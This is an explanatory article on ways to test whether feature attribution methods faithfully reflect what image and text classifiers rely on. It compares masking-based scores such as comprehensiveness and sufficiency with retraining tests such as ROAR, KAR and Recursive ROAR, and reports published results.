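# Testing whether highlighted input features matter to a model: alternatives to masking

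## What do faithfulness tests measure, and why can masking mislead them?

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They give a score to each feature of the input, such as a word in a film review, a pixel in a photograph or a connection in a graph. Each score is meant to measure how much the feature mattered to the output, and the list of scores is called an attribution. Developers use attributions to find out whether a model relies on spurious cues, and clinicians can use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal to pick those reasons with an attribution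 method.

Such uses depend on faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. The most common proxy is to remove the highlighted features and see how the output changes. Most models need an input of fixed shape, so researchers usually remove features by masking them, which means replacing them with a fixed uninformative value, such as a grey pixel or a special [MASK] token.

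### Models, gradients and attribution methods

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. It outputs a probability for each class, and the highest probability is its confidence. Before the model processes text, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the labels in the training data. The weights start at random values, and a number called the random seed determines those values and the order of the training examples.

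Because the model is a function from numbers to numbers, one can calculate how fast its output would rise or fall if a single input number changed very slightly. That rate is the gradient. Several attribution methods build on it, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out their formulas side by side. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $x_i$ for feature $i$. The plain gradient method uses $\partial f/\partial x_i$ as the score. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's own value. Both can miss a feature that matters a great deal, because a model whose output has levelled off near certainty barely responds to a slight change in anything. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the real one:

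$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The resulting scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients.

Other methods need no gradients. Leave-one-out, called occlusion in work on images, removes one feature at a time and records the fall in the output. LIME switches off random groups of features, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses its coefficients as the scores. Many researchers have also read attention weights as an attribution. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, calculate these weights to set how much each token's representation draws on every other token.

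These methods often contradict each other, so anyone choosing among them needs a way to test them. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, as reported by Sarpong and Commey.

### Why people cannot be the judges

Asking people whether the highlighted words make sense measures plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation looks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

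Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions is also a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness tests should not use human ratings or words that people have marked as "correct". They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong in some cases.

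Available measurements show little correlation between how well attributions overlap with human-marked words and how well they do on a removal test. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the two in three language models, using a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was below 0.04 in magnitude for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could not rule out a weak correlation, but it would have detected a strong one.

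### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two scores have become the standard form of the removal test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined them as follows. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for the full input, and let $R$ be the set of highlighted features. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)$$

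$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only } R)$$

Both scores measure confidence in the same class, even if the model would predict a different one for the altered input. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence falls when the highlighted features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlighted features are kept, and lower is better, although the name suggests the reverse.

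In an invented example, a classifier labels a film review positive with confidence 0.95, and an attribution method highlights four words. Without those words, the confidence is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. With only those words, it is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Both are good scores. Either score can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that confidence rose when the highlighted words were removed, which would be odd if they were the reason for the prediction.

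Attributions give every feature a score, so the tester has to decide how many of the top-scoring ones count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also run it on features picked at random. This baseline is needed because deleting enough words will hurt almost any prediction. On film reviews, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, attention 0.129 and LIME 0.187. But attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), so human judges might well have picked attention even though it did worse on the removal test.

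The two scores can also disagree. Suppose the invented review praises the film twice, and a second attribution method highlights only one of the phrases. Keeping that phrase alone might leave confidence at 0.93, for an excellent sufficiency of 0.02. Removing it leaves the other phrase in place, so confidence might fall only to 0.94, for a comprehensiveness of 0.01. The second highlight therefore scores better than the first on sufficiency but much worse on comprehensiveness. This happens because of redundancy, where several features carry the same information and removing one of them loses nothing.

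Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, which is based on how well the attribution scores predict the change in output when features shift by random amounts. They accept this, because they think asking for a "faithful" explanation is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. For example, sufficiency can check a lender's claim that certain facts were enough to refuse a loan, while comprehensiveness is a closer match for the claim that it would not have refused the loan without them.

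Large language models can answer many questions from knowledge stored in their weights, whatever the accompanying passage contains. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason to call removal tests unreliable for these models. But if the answer stays the same when the highlighted words are removed, those words should not have been highlighted, and a low comprehensiveness score is correct. The problem is more serious when the output changes for a reason other than the model's reliance on those words.

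### Inputs unlike the training data

Both scores depend on the model's output for an input with parts masked or deleted. A photograph dotted with grey squares, or a review reduced to four disconnected words, is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data the model was trained on. Training never shaped the model's output for such inputs, so its confidence may fall as much because the input is strange as because evidence is missing.

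Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The model was right on 76.68% of clean images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, the same model's accuracy fell to 0.5%, not far above guessing. But new models trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

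The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to support most of the original accuracy. The first model lost 76 points, while a model trained on such images loses only 13. The removed pixels were chosen at random, so a tester who inferred from the fall to 0.5% that they were vital would be badly wrong. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

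Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. As they removed more patches, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. It was classifying the mask, since a photograph with black squares scattered over it resembles a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

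The model's predictions flipped quickly even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated in meaning to the original ones. For comparison, they used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so they could drop the unwanted patches from the computation instead of blacking them out. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

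The bias then made the test of attributions unreliable. Jain and colleagues compared four sets of highlights: LIME's for the model under test, LIME's for the same architecture trained from another seed, LIME's for a model of the other architecture, and random ones. They removed the top features from each set and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, all four sets changed the prediction about equally often, so either LIME's highlights were no better than random or the test could not detect the difference. On the vision transformer with dropped patches, removing the model's own highlights changed the prediction clearly more often than removing the others, and removing random ones changed few predictions.

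That experiment changed both the architecture and the way patches were removed, so we can't tell from it alone which change helps. Two other results suggest that the removal method and training both matter. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, the four sets of highlights separated for that model too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the bias in a vision transformer when they blacked out patches instead of dropping them. Their model correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but the label changed to "healthy" after they masked parts of the scan that were irrelevant to the diagnosis and left the tumour visible.

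Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias with a formula that Jain and colleagues introduced. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after random masking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model classifies 50% of clean scans and 90% of masked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the proportions don't change, the bias is zero. The formula measures an overall shift towards one class and does not detect errors that cancel out.

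A bias of this kind can decide which attribution method wins. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested attribution methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. The test removed patches in order of importance and summarised the decline in confidence as an area, where a smaller area means a better attribution. When patches were replaced with an extreme black value, random removal scored 0.355 and every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none was clearly different from chance. When patches were left out of the transformer's computation instead, random removal scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The scans, model and attributions were the same both times. The classifier was right only 57% of the time and the test set held 116 scans, so the ranking may not carry over to other models. Still, noise alone can't easily explain why the differences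 all but disappeared with black patches.

Faithfulness results for language models also depend on how the text is masked. Basu and Chakraborty kept the highlighted words of a text and either deleted the rest or filled the gaps with words from other texts. They then counted how often the highlight preserved the prediction better than random selections of equal size. For one model, Llama-3.2, on the sentence-pair task, attention beat the random selections 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under filling. The first figure would count as strong evidence of faithfulness, while the second is below chance. That gap was the largest among the 28 combinations of model and dataset they compared for attention, and in 23 of them the choice of procedure did not move the result across their threshold for positive evidence. A random baseline catches the crudest errors because the random selections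 suffer the same kind of damage, but the result can still depend on how the text was damaged.

### What people take a score to report

The usual complaint about masking is that it leaves unclear whether the model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this complaint is confused. For a fixed, trained model, replacing the features must have caused the fall, because nothing else changed. Training on such inputs would have changed the output, but it would also have produced a different model, whose behaviour is not evidence about the original.

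The point counts against a quick reading of the ImageNet experiment. The 63.53% accuracy comes from newly trained models, which may use cues that the original never used. It shows how much information was left in the damaged images, not what the original model relied on.

Hase and colleagues still want to avoid off-distribution inputs, for a reason they take from a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. That paper concerns two-stage classifiers, in which a selector picks some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selector could decide the verdict itself and encode it in the positions of the words it picks, say by picking words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The selected words would still look like a perfectly faithful explanation, because the predictor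 receives nothing else. To check for such a code, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the positions of the selected words. For one two-stage system, it predicted the verdict on film-review sentences 59.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the code was available to the predictor, but not that the predictor used it. They call such an explanation misaligned, because it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

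Hase and colleagues apply the idea to attributions. They suggest that people who hear that a word was "important" to a model expect to learn how the model has come to treat that word as evidence, given its training data. People don't expect the explanation to reflect the random seed or the model's prior, which is the leanings its design and settings give it before training. Training limits those influences on familiar inputs, but not on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

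Their example is a sentiment classifier made by training BERT, an older language model, on a sentiment dictionary, so that every training input is a single word with a label. To test how much "superb" mattered, one replaces it with [MASK]. Because the input has only one word, the altered input is always just [MASK], whatever the original word was. BERT's earlier general training, in which it learned to fill in hidden words, included that token, but no example in the dictionary labelled it positive or negative. The classifier's output for [MASK] is therefore arbitrary and depends on the random seed and the training settings.

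Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different seeds, both label "superb" positive with confidence 0.98. For a lone [MASK], the first copy gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.48 in the first copy and 0.08 in the second. Each score correctly measures the drop caused by the replacement, but the scores differ only because the copies respond differently to [MASK]. The copies may have learned exactly the same thing about "superb".

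How much this argument matters depends on the purpose of the test. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds also affect ordinary predictions, so the difference is one of degree, and a real review with two masked words is much closer to the training data than a lone [MASK] is. An engineer who wants to know how a deployed system will handle missing fields has good reason to test it on inputs with missing fields, and the effects of its seed are part of the answer. The argument seems sound for the more common question of what the model has learned to rely on, and it is stronger than the complaint it replaces because it doesn't require a comparison with another model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise defines faithfulness so that a masking test is valid only if the model encountered masked contexts during training.

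There are two ways to satisfy that condition, or come near it. One is to adapt the model to the altered inputs. Hooker and colleagues train new models on data with the highlighted features removed, Hase and colleagues include partly masked texts in the original training, and Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and fit a small linear correction to its outputs. The evaluation model, the one tested, may then differ from the task model, the one whose behaviour needs explaining. The other way is to alter the inputs less, by filling the gaps with realistic content, weakening features without deleting them, or making changes too small for a person to notice. This leaves the task model unchanged, but testers then have to show that the altered inputs resemble its training data and that the information supposedly removed is gone.

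## Does retraining the model after removal give a fair test?

Retraining addresses the mismatch between masked inputs and a model's original training data by training on masked inputs. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They delete the features that an attribution method scores highest from every example in a dataset, train a new model on the result, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with grey pixels, low accuracy probably means that the deletion removed useful information.

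### How ROAR works

For an image classifier, the test runs as follows.

1. Train the task model on the original images and use it to calculate an attribution for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring *t*% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Take a model with the same architecture, start it from random weights, train it on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
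4. Repeat step 3 with several random seeds and average the results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other values of *t*, and again with rankings that ignore the task model.

Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five models at each level. Their controls were the random baseline and a Sobel filter, a fixed edge-detection formula that scores each pixel by how sharply the image changes around it. Attribution methods, unlike the controls, have access to the model's weights, so a useful method should lower accuracy more than either control does.

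A large fall in accuracy is good evidence for the attribution method. If accuracy barely changes, the result is ambiguous. The attribution may be wrong because the task model never used the removed features, or it could still be right if the remaining features carry the same information.

The model trained in step 3 is also not the model that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if removing features hurts a new model of the same architecture, those features were very likely informative to the old one. That is a reasonable basis for comparing attribution methods across a whole dataset, but *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that retraining tests do not directly assess the explanation of a specific instance. A bank, for example, could not use ROAR to check the reasons it gave to one rejected applicant.

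### A check on artificial data

To show what retraining adds, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the informative features. Each example has a yes-or-no label and 16 features, and the value of feature $i$ is

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

The label is "yes" whenever the number $z$ is positive. The multipliers $a_i$ and $d_i$ stay the same for the whole dataset, and $a_i$ is zero for all but the first four features, so only those four depend on $z$. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, which is typically about ten times as large as the signal. The last term adds a little separate noise to each feature.

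One test of ROAR (remove and retrain) used a linear model and removed features in three orders: informative ones first, random, and informative ones last. The last order is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly under it, so a tester would have mistaken it for a good ranking. Retraining revealed that the ranking was bad, because accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed, when all twelve uninformative features were gone and only informative ones remained.

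Removing features that contain nothing about the label made the first model less accurate because it used those features to cancel noise in others. In a smaller, invented example, let $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$, and let $x_2$ and $x_3$ both equal $\eta$. A linear model can cancel the noise by calculating $x_1 - (x_2 + x_3)/2$, which equals $z/10$ and gives the right label every time. If a tester replaces $x_2$ with its average value, zero, the same calculation gives $z/10 + \eta/2$, and the model is right only about 56% of the time. A retrained model can calculate $x_1 - x_3$ instead and be right every time.

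So the task could be done without $x_2$, but the original model did rely on it. The linear model for the 16 features cancels noise in the same way, and its drop in accuracy without retraining reflected what that model relied on. The ranking was the worst possible only as a ranking of which features carry information about the label. The experiment therefore supports ROAR more strongly as a test of where that information lies than as a test of faithfulness, which concerns what one particular model relied on.

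### Results on photographs

The main experiments used ResNet-50 and photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings, built mostly from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backprop. Guided backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The table gives the retrained models' accuracy after removal of the top 90% of pixels, where lower accuracy is better for the attribution method.

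| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backprop | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

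All three basic methods did worse than random removal and the edge filter at this level. At 10% removal, guided backprop beat random removal on each dataset, but by less than two points. Ordinary SmoothGrad, run with 15 noisy copies of each image, did worse still in some cases. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02% without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest, less than two points below the accuracy on intact photographs.

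SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. If the gradients for one pixel are 3, −3, 2 and −2 across four copies, and those for another are all 1, SmoothGrad gives the first pixel a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 6.5 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 6.5 and 0, so both reverse the order. The two methods tend to give similar scores because the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, and for many images the average gradient is small.

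Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Squaring a basic method's scores without averaging made it only slightly better than random. They also observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Some of their advantage may therefore come from how ROAR treats negative scores and smooth maps rather than from faithfulness.

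Other experiments have also found that the basic methods do poorly. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, ran ROAR on Birdsnap and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Removing the pixels that plain or integrated gradients scored highest again left the main objects recognisable, and the retrained models could still classify them. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer of the network, did much better. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found the same pattern on three datasets. On handwritten digits, a model retrained without the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients scored highest was still right 97.02% of the time, compared with 78.62% after random removal. Cai and colleagues blame the test for these results, not the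 attribution methods.

### Keeping the top features instead

ROAR is the retrained counterpart of comprehensiveness. Hooker and colleagues also tried a retrained counterpart of sufficiency, called KAR, for "keep and retrain". It keeps the top-scoring pixels, replaces the others and trains a new model, so higher accuracy is better. They judged KAR the weaker test because the accuracies of the different methods were closer together. They argue that this happens because it is easier to find some pixels that can support a classification than to find the ones whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

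Their figures also show that KAR can rank the methods differently from ROAR. On Birdsnap, models trained on only the top 10% of pixels reached 62.64% accuracy with integrated gradients, 55.03% with VarGrad and 37.24% with random selection. Integrated gradients came first here but did far worse than random selection under ROAR. The two results are compatible because a method like this finds enough evidence but not all of it. A model trained on only the bottom 10% of integrated gradients' ranking still reached 60.30%, so both ends of the ranking held plenty of information.

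Cai and colleagues dispute that KAR is poor at distinguishing between methods. They argue that ROAR looked better at this partly because the original comparison mixed methods that keep the sign of a score with methods that discard it. In their own tests on STL-10, another set of photographs, they kept 10% of the pixels and retrained. Accuracy was 60.19% for random selection, 60.42% for plain gradients, 62.71% for SmoothGrad and 71.99% for integrated gradients. The separation is clear enough to be useful, at least for integrated gradients.

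Training a new model on only the highlighted features is also common outside this debate. An online catalogue of explanation tests from the German research centre DFKI lists seven studies that did this. It describes such tests as measuring how informative a method's selected features are, on average.

### The cost of retraining

Masking the inputs to a trained model requires no further training, whereas ROAR took 450 training runs per dataset (18 rankings × five removal levels × five runs). Adding KAR doubled that to 900, or 2,700 over the three datasets.

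Computing the attributions also adds work, because the tester needs them for the training images as well as the test images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. Hooker and colleagues used 25 gradients for each integrated-gradients attribution and 15 noisy copies of the image for each smoothed attribution, so smoothed integrated gradients took 375 gradient calculations per image, or roughly 480 million for the training set.

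Most later users have run the test on a smaller scale. Khakzar and colleagues trained three models for each of eight methods at five removal levels, which is 120 runs per dataset, and left out ImageNet because of the computation required. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR and KAR among the more defensible tests available, but say that researchers have applied them only at small scale for the same reason.

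### Redundancy and Recursive ROAR

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the redundancy problem with a short film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier could label it positive because of "great" alone, and a faithful attribution would then give "great" a high score and "liked" a low one. ROAR masks "great" and trains a new model, which learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, so the attribution method scores poorly even though it correctly identified the word the original model used.

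Hooker and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed testing several removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last of a group of redundant features is removed. That works if the attribution method ranks the redundant features close together, but if the model ignores "liked", a faithful method need not rank it near "great". They recommended recalculating the scores after each retraining for decision stumps, which classify by a single feature, but thought this unnecessary for deep networks.

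Madsen and colleagues recalculate the scores for neural networks too, in a procedure they call Recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10% of tokens in each text, retrain, and calculate attributions from the new model. Then they mask the next 10%, keeping the earlier masks, and repeat until every token is masked. In the review, the first round masks "great". The retrained model has to use "liked", so a faithful method now scores that word highly and the second round masks it.

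They tested the idea on the same 16-feature data, using a linear model's weights as the attribution. Accuracy fell more slowly with ordinary ROAR, which ranks the features once, than when the four informative features were removed first. Recursive ROAR matched that ideal order exactly. This is only one simple problem, but it is the one used to argue for the original test.

Redundancy also changed results on real text. In one dataset, the model detects diabetes from hospital records that are often thousands of tokens long. Plain gradients did not count as faithful for these records under ordinary ROAR, but they did under Recursive ROAR. Deep networks can therefore need the recalculation, at least for long and repetitive inputs.

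Redundancy can still distort the test when each round masks a tenth of the tokens, because one round may mask many tokens before the model is retrained and can switch to their substitutes. When Madsen and colleagues masked one token per round in the diabetes records, performance with integrated gradients fell to 55% after ten tokens. With the usual 10% steps, it was still 65% after about 51 tokens. Smaller steps are more accurate but require more rounds of training. These rounds must run one after another, whereas the removal levels of ordinary ROAR can run at the same time.

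The procedure also moves further from the original task model, because from the second round on, each attribution explains a model newly trained for the test. Madsen and colleagues accept that they are evaluating an attribution method for an architecture and a task, not for one trained model.

### Summarising the curve in one number

Recursive ROAR produces two curves of performance against the share of tokens masked, one for the attribution method and one for random masking. Madsen and colleagues reduce them to a single score, the relative area between curves, or RACU. Let $r_i$ be the share masked at step $i$, $b_i$ the performance after random masking, $p_i$ the performance after masking by attribution, and $b_I$ the performance when everything is masked. Then

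$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

The numerator is the area between the two curves. The denominator is the area between the random curve and the floor, which is the model's performance when it sees no tokens. The following example uses invented accuracies.

| Share masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
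|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 90 | 84 | 76 | 66 | 50 |
| Masking by attribution | 90 | 70 | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| Gap between the two | 0 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Random masking minus the floor | 40 | 34 | 26 | 16 | 0 |

Averaging neighbouring gaps gives 7, 15, 14 and 6, which add up to 42. Multiplying by the step width of 0.25 gives an area of 10.5. The same calculation on the bottom row gives 37 + 30 + 21 + 8 = 96, and an area of 24. RACU is 10.5/24, or about 44%. A score of zero means the method is no better than random overall, and a negative score means it is worse. A method would approach 100% if its first few deletions brought performance down to the floor.

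The score is unstable when the floor is high, because the denominator is then small. In SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Madsen and colleagues masked only one sentence of each pair. One of their models still scored 71% using the other sentence alone, compared with 91% on the full input.

### Eight text datasets

Madsen and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, and to an LSTM with an attention layer on top. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text token by token. The eight datasets were two sets of film reviews (IMDB and SST), hospital records for anaemia and for diabetes, SNLI, and three sets of artificial question-answering puzzles (bAbI-1 to bAbI-3). The table shows RACU for three of the four attribution methods. Madsen and colleagues did not test attention for RoBERTa, because there is no agreed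 way to convert its many attention layers into scores.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
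| SST | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 64.2% | 48.2% |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4% | 66.3% | 34.6% | 57.8% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

No method is best for every dataset and model. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients' scores range from −27.9% on bAbI-3 to 56.7% on SNLI, the best result for that dataset. With the LSTM, their score on SNLI is −13.9%. Integrated gradients also need about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. Attention, which needs no extra computation, was among the best methods for the LSTM on every dataset except SST.

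Some of these scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the −27.9% runs from about −77% to −10%, so the score is below zero but its size is very uncertain. On the same dataset, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at one point as more tokens were removed. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to class leakage, where the pattern of removed words reveals the correct label. Still, the variation between tasks and architectures is far too large for these problems to explain all of it, so a result for one model on one dataset is a poor guide to which method will do well on other models or datasets.

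### Retraining tests since 2025

Designers of new attribution methods still use ROAR as a benchmark. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that after removing the half of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images that its new method ranked most important, the retrained model's accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any competing method. The paper concludes that its method identifies the features essential to the model's decision. Retraining supports the narrower conclusion that the method found pixels a new model needs to classify the images accurately.

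Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran the test on two tables of personal data, one for predicting income and one for predicting credit-card default. He averaged the attributions over all the people in each dataset and removed the same columns for everyone. The pattern of missing features never varies, so it can't leak information. But as Katakam notes, this tests only a general ranking of the columns, not the explanations of individual decisions.

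Five methods scored almost the same, and he concludes that they identify comparably important features. On the income data, the reported areas correspond to average retrained accuracies between 78.8% and 80.1%, compared with 81.5% with nothing removed. Accuracy had little room to fall, and the reported scores include no random ranking, so the similar results could equally mean that the test can't distinguish the methods. On artificial data with known correct attributions, the same five methods differed clearly. In the simplest task, they assigned between 6.6% and 29.9% of their total score to pure noise features.

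Others have changed the test so that it takes less computation. *TIB* (2026) explains CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. It removes the top 25% of features from the pictures or captions and then fine-tunes CLIP, which means training the existing model further instead of starting from random weights. Cai and colleagues go further and fine-tune only the last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. They estimate that this is 100 times faster than full retraining, and it leaves most of the task model unchanged. *H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a way to find groups of interacting pixels, avoids ROAR because it takes too much computation and uses a test that fills the gaps in the image instead.

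Researchers also use the name for experiments that don't test an attribution method. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, haematologists ranked visible features of blood cells, such as the colour of the cytoplasm, by their importance for diagnosis. The researchers then removed the top five in turn, retraining the model each time. The results show whether these features help a model classify cells, but they don't depend on what an attribution method highlights.

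Medical researchers have used ROAR to choose a method for practical use. Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, compared seven attribution methods on brain scans from 884 people. Their classifier took as input 1,000 correlations between the activity of different brain regions, and it was small enough to retrain many times. Integrated gradients was the most reliable method in this test, although it had done worse than random on photographs. The highlighted connections pointed to regions that process vision.

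ROAR can show that those connections help to separate the two groups in this dataset. It cannot show whether they reflect autism or some other difference between the groups, because removing either kind of cue would lower the retrained model's accuracy. Vidya and colleagues therefore compared the regions with independent genetic and brain-imaging studies, and the evidence for a biological interpretation comes from that comparison.

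## Why can retraining tests rank sound explanations below random ones?

Under ROAR (remove and retrain), deleting the pixels that plain or integrated gradients scored highest lowered a newly trained model's accuracy less than deleting random pixels did. Poor attribution methods could explain this result, but researchers have since found several ways in which an attribution that correctly describes the task model could also produce it. They have proposed changes to the test to address these problems.

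### The retrained model may use other features

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) note that an attribution might describe either how much a feature mattered to a particular model or how informative the feature is in the data, regardless of any model. These can differ, because a model can ignore many informative features, and an overfitted model uses features that carry no general information. ROAR trains a new model, which can use other parts of the input, so they conclude that it tests attributions as descriptions of the data, and they left it out of their comparison of tests for that reason.

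Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls more after removing the highlighted features and retraining than after removing random ones, that is still good evidence about the original model. This is a reason to trust good scores but not bad ones, since the retrained model may have found a substitute for features the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues accept that point for models with built-in feature selection, such as a linear model trained under a penalty that forces it to ignore most inputs. For these models, the tester should delete the ignored features before retraining so that the new model can't use them. They think deep networks don't need this precaution. Cai and colleagues disagree, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will use every relevant feature.

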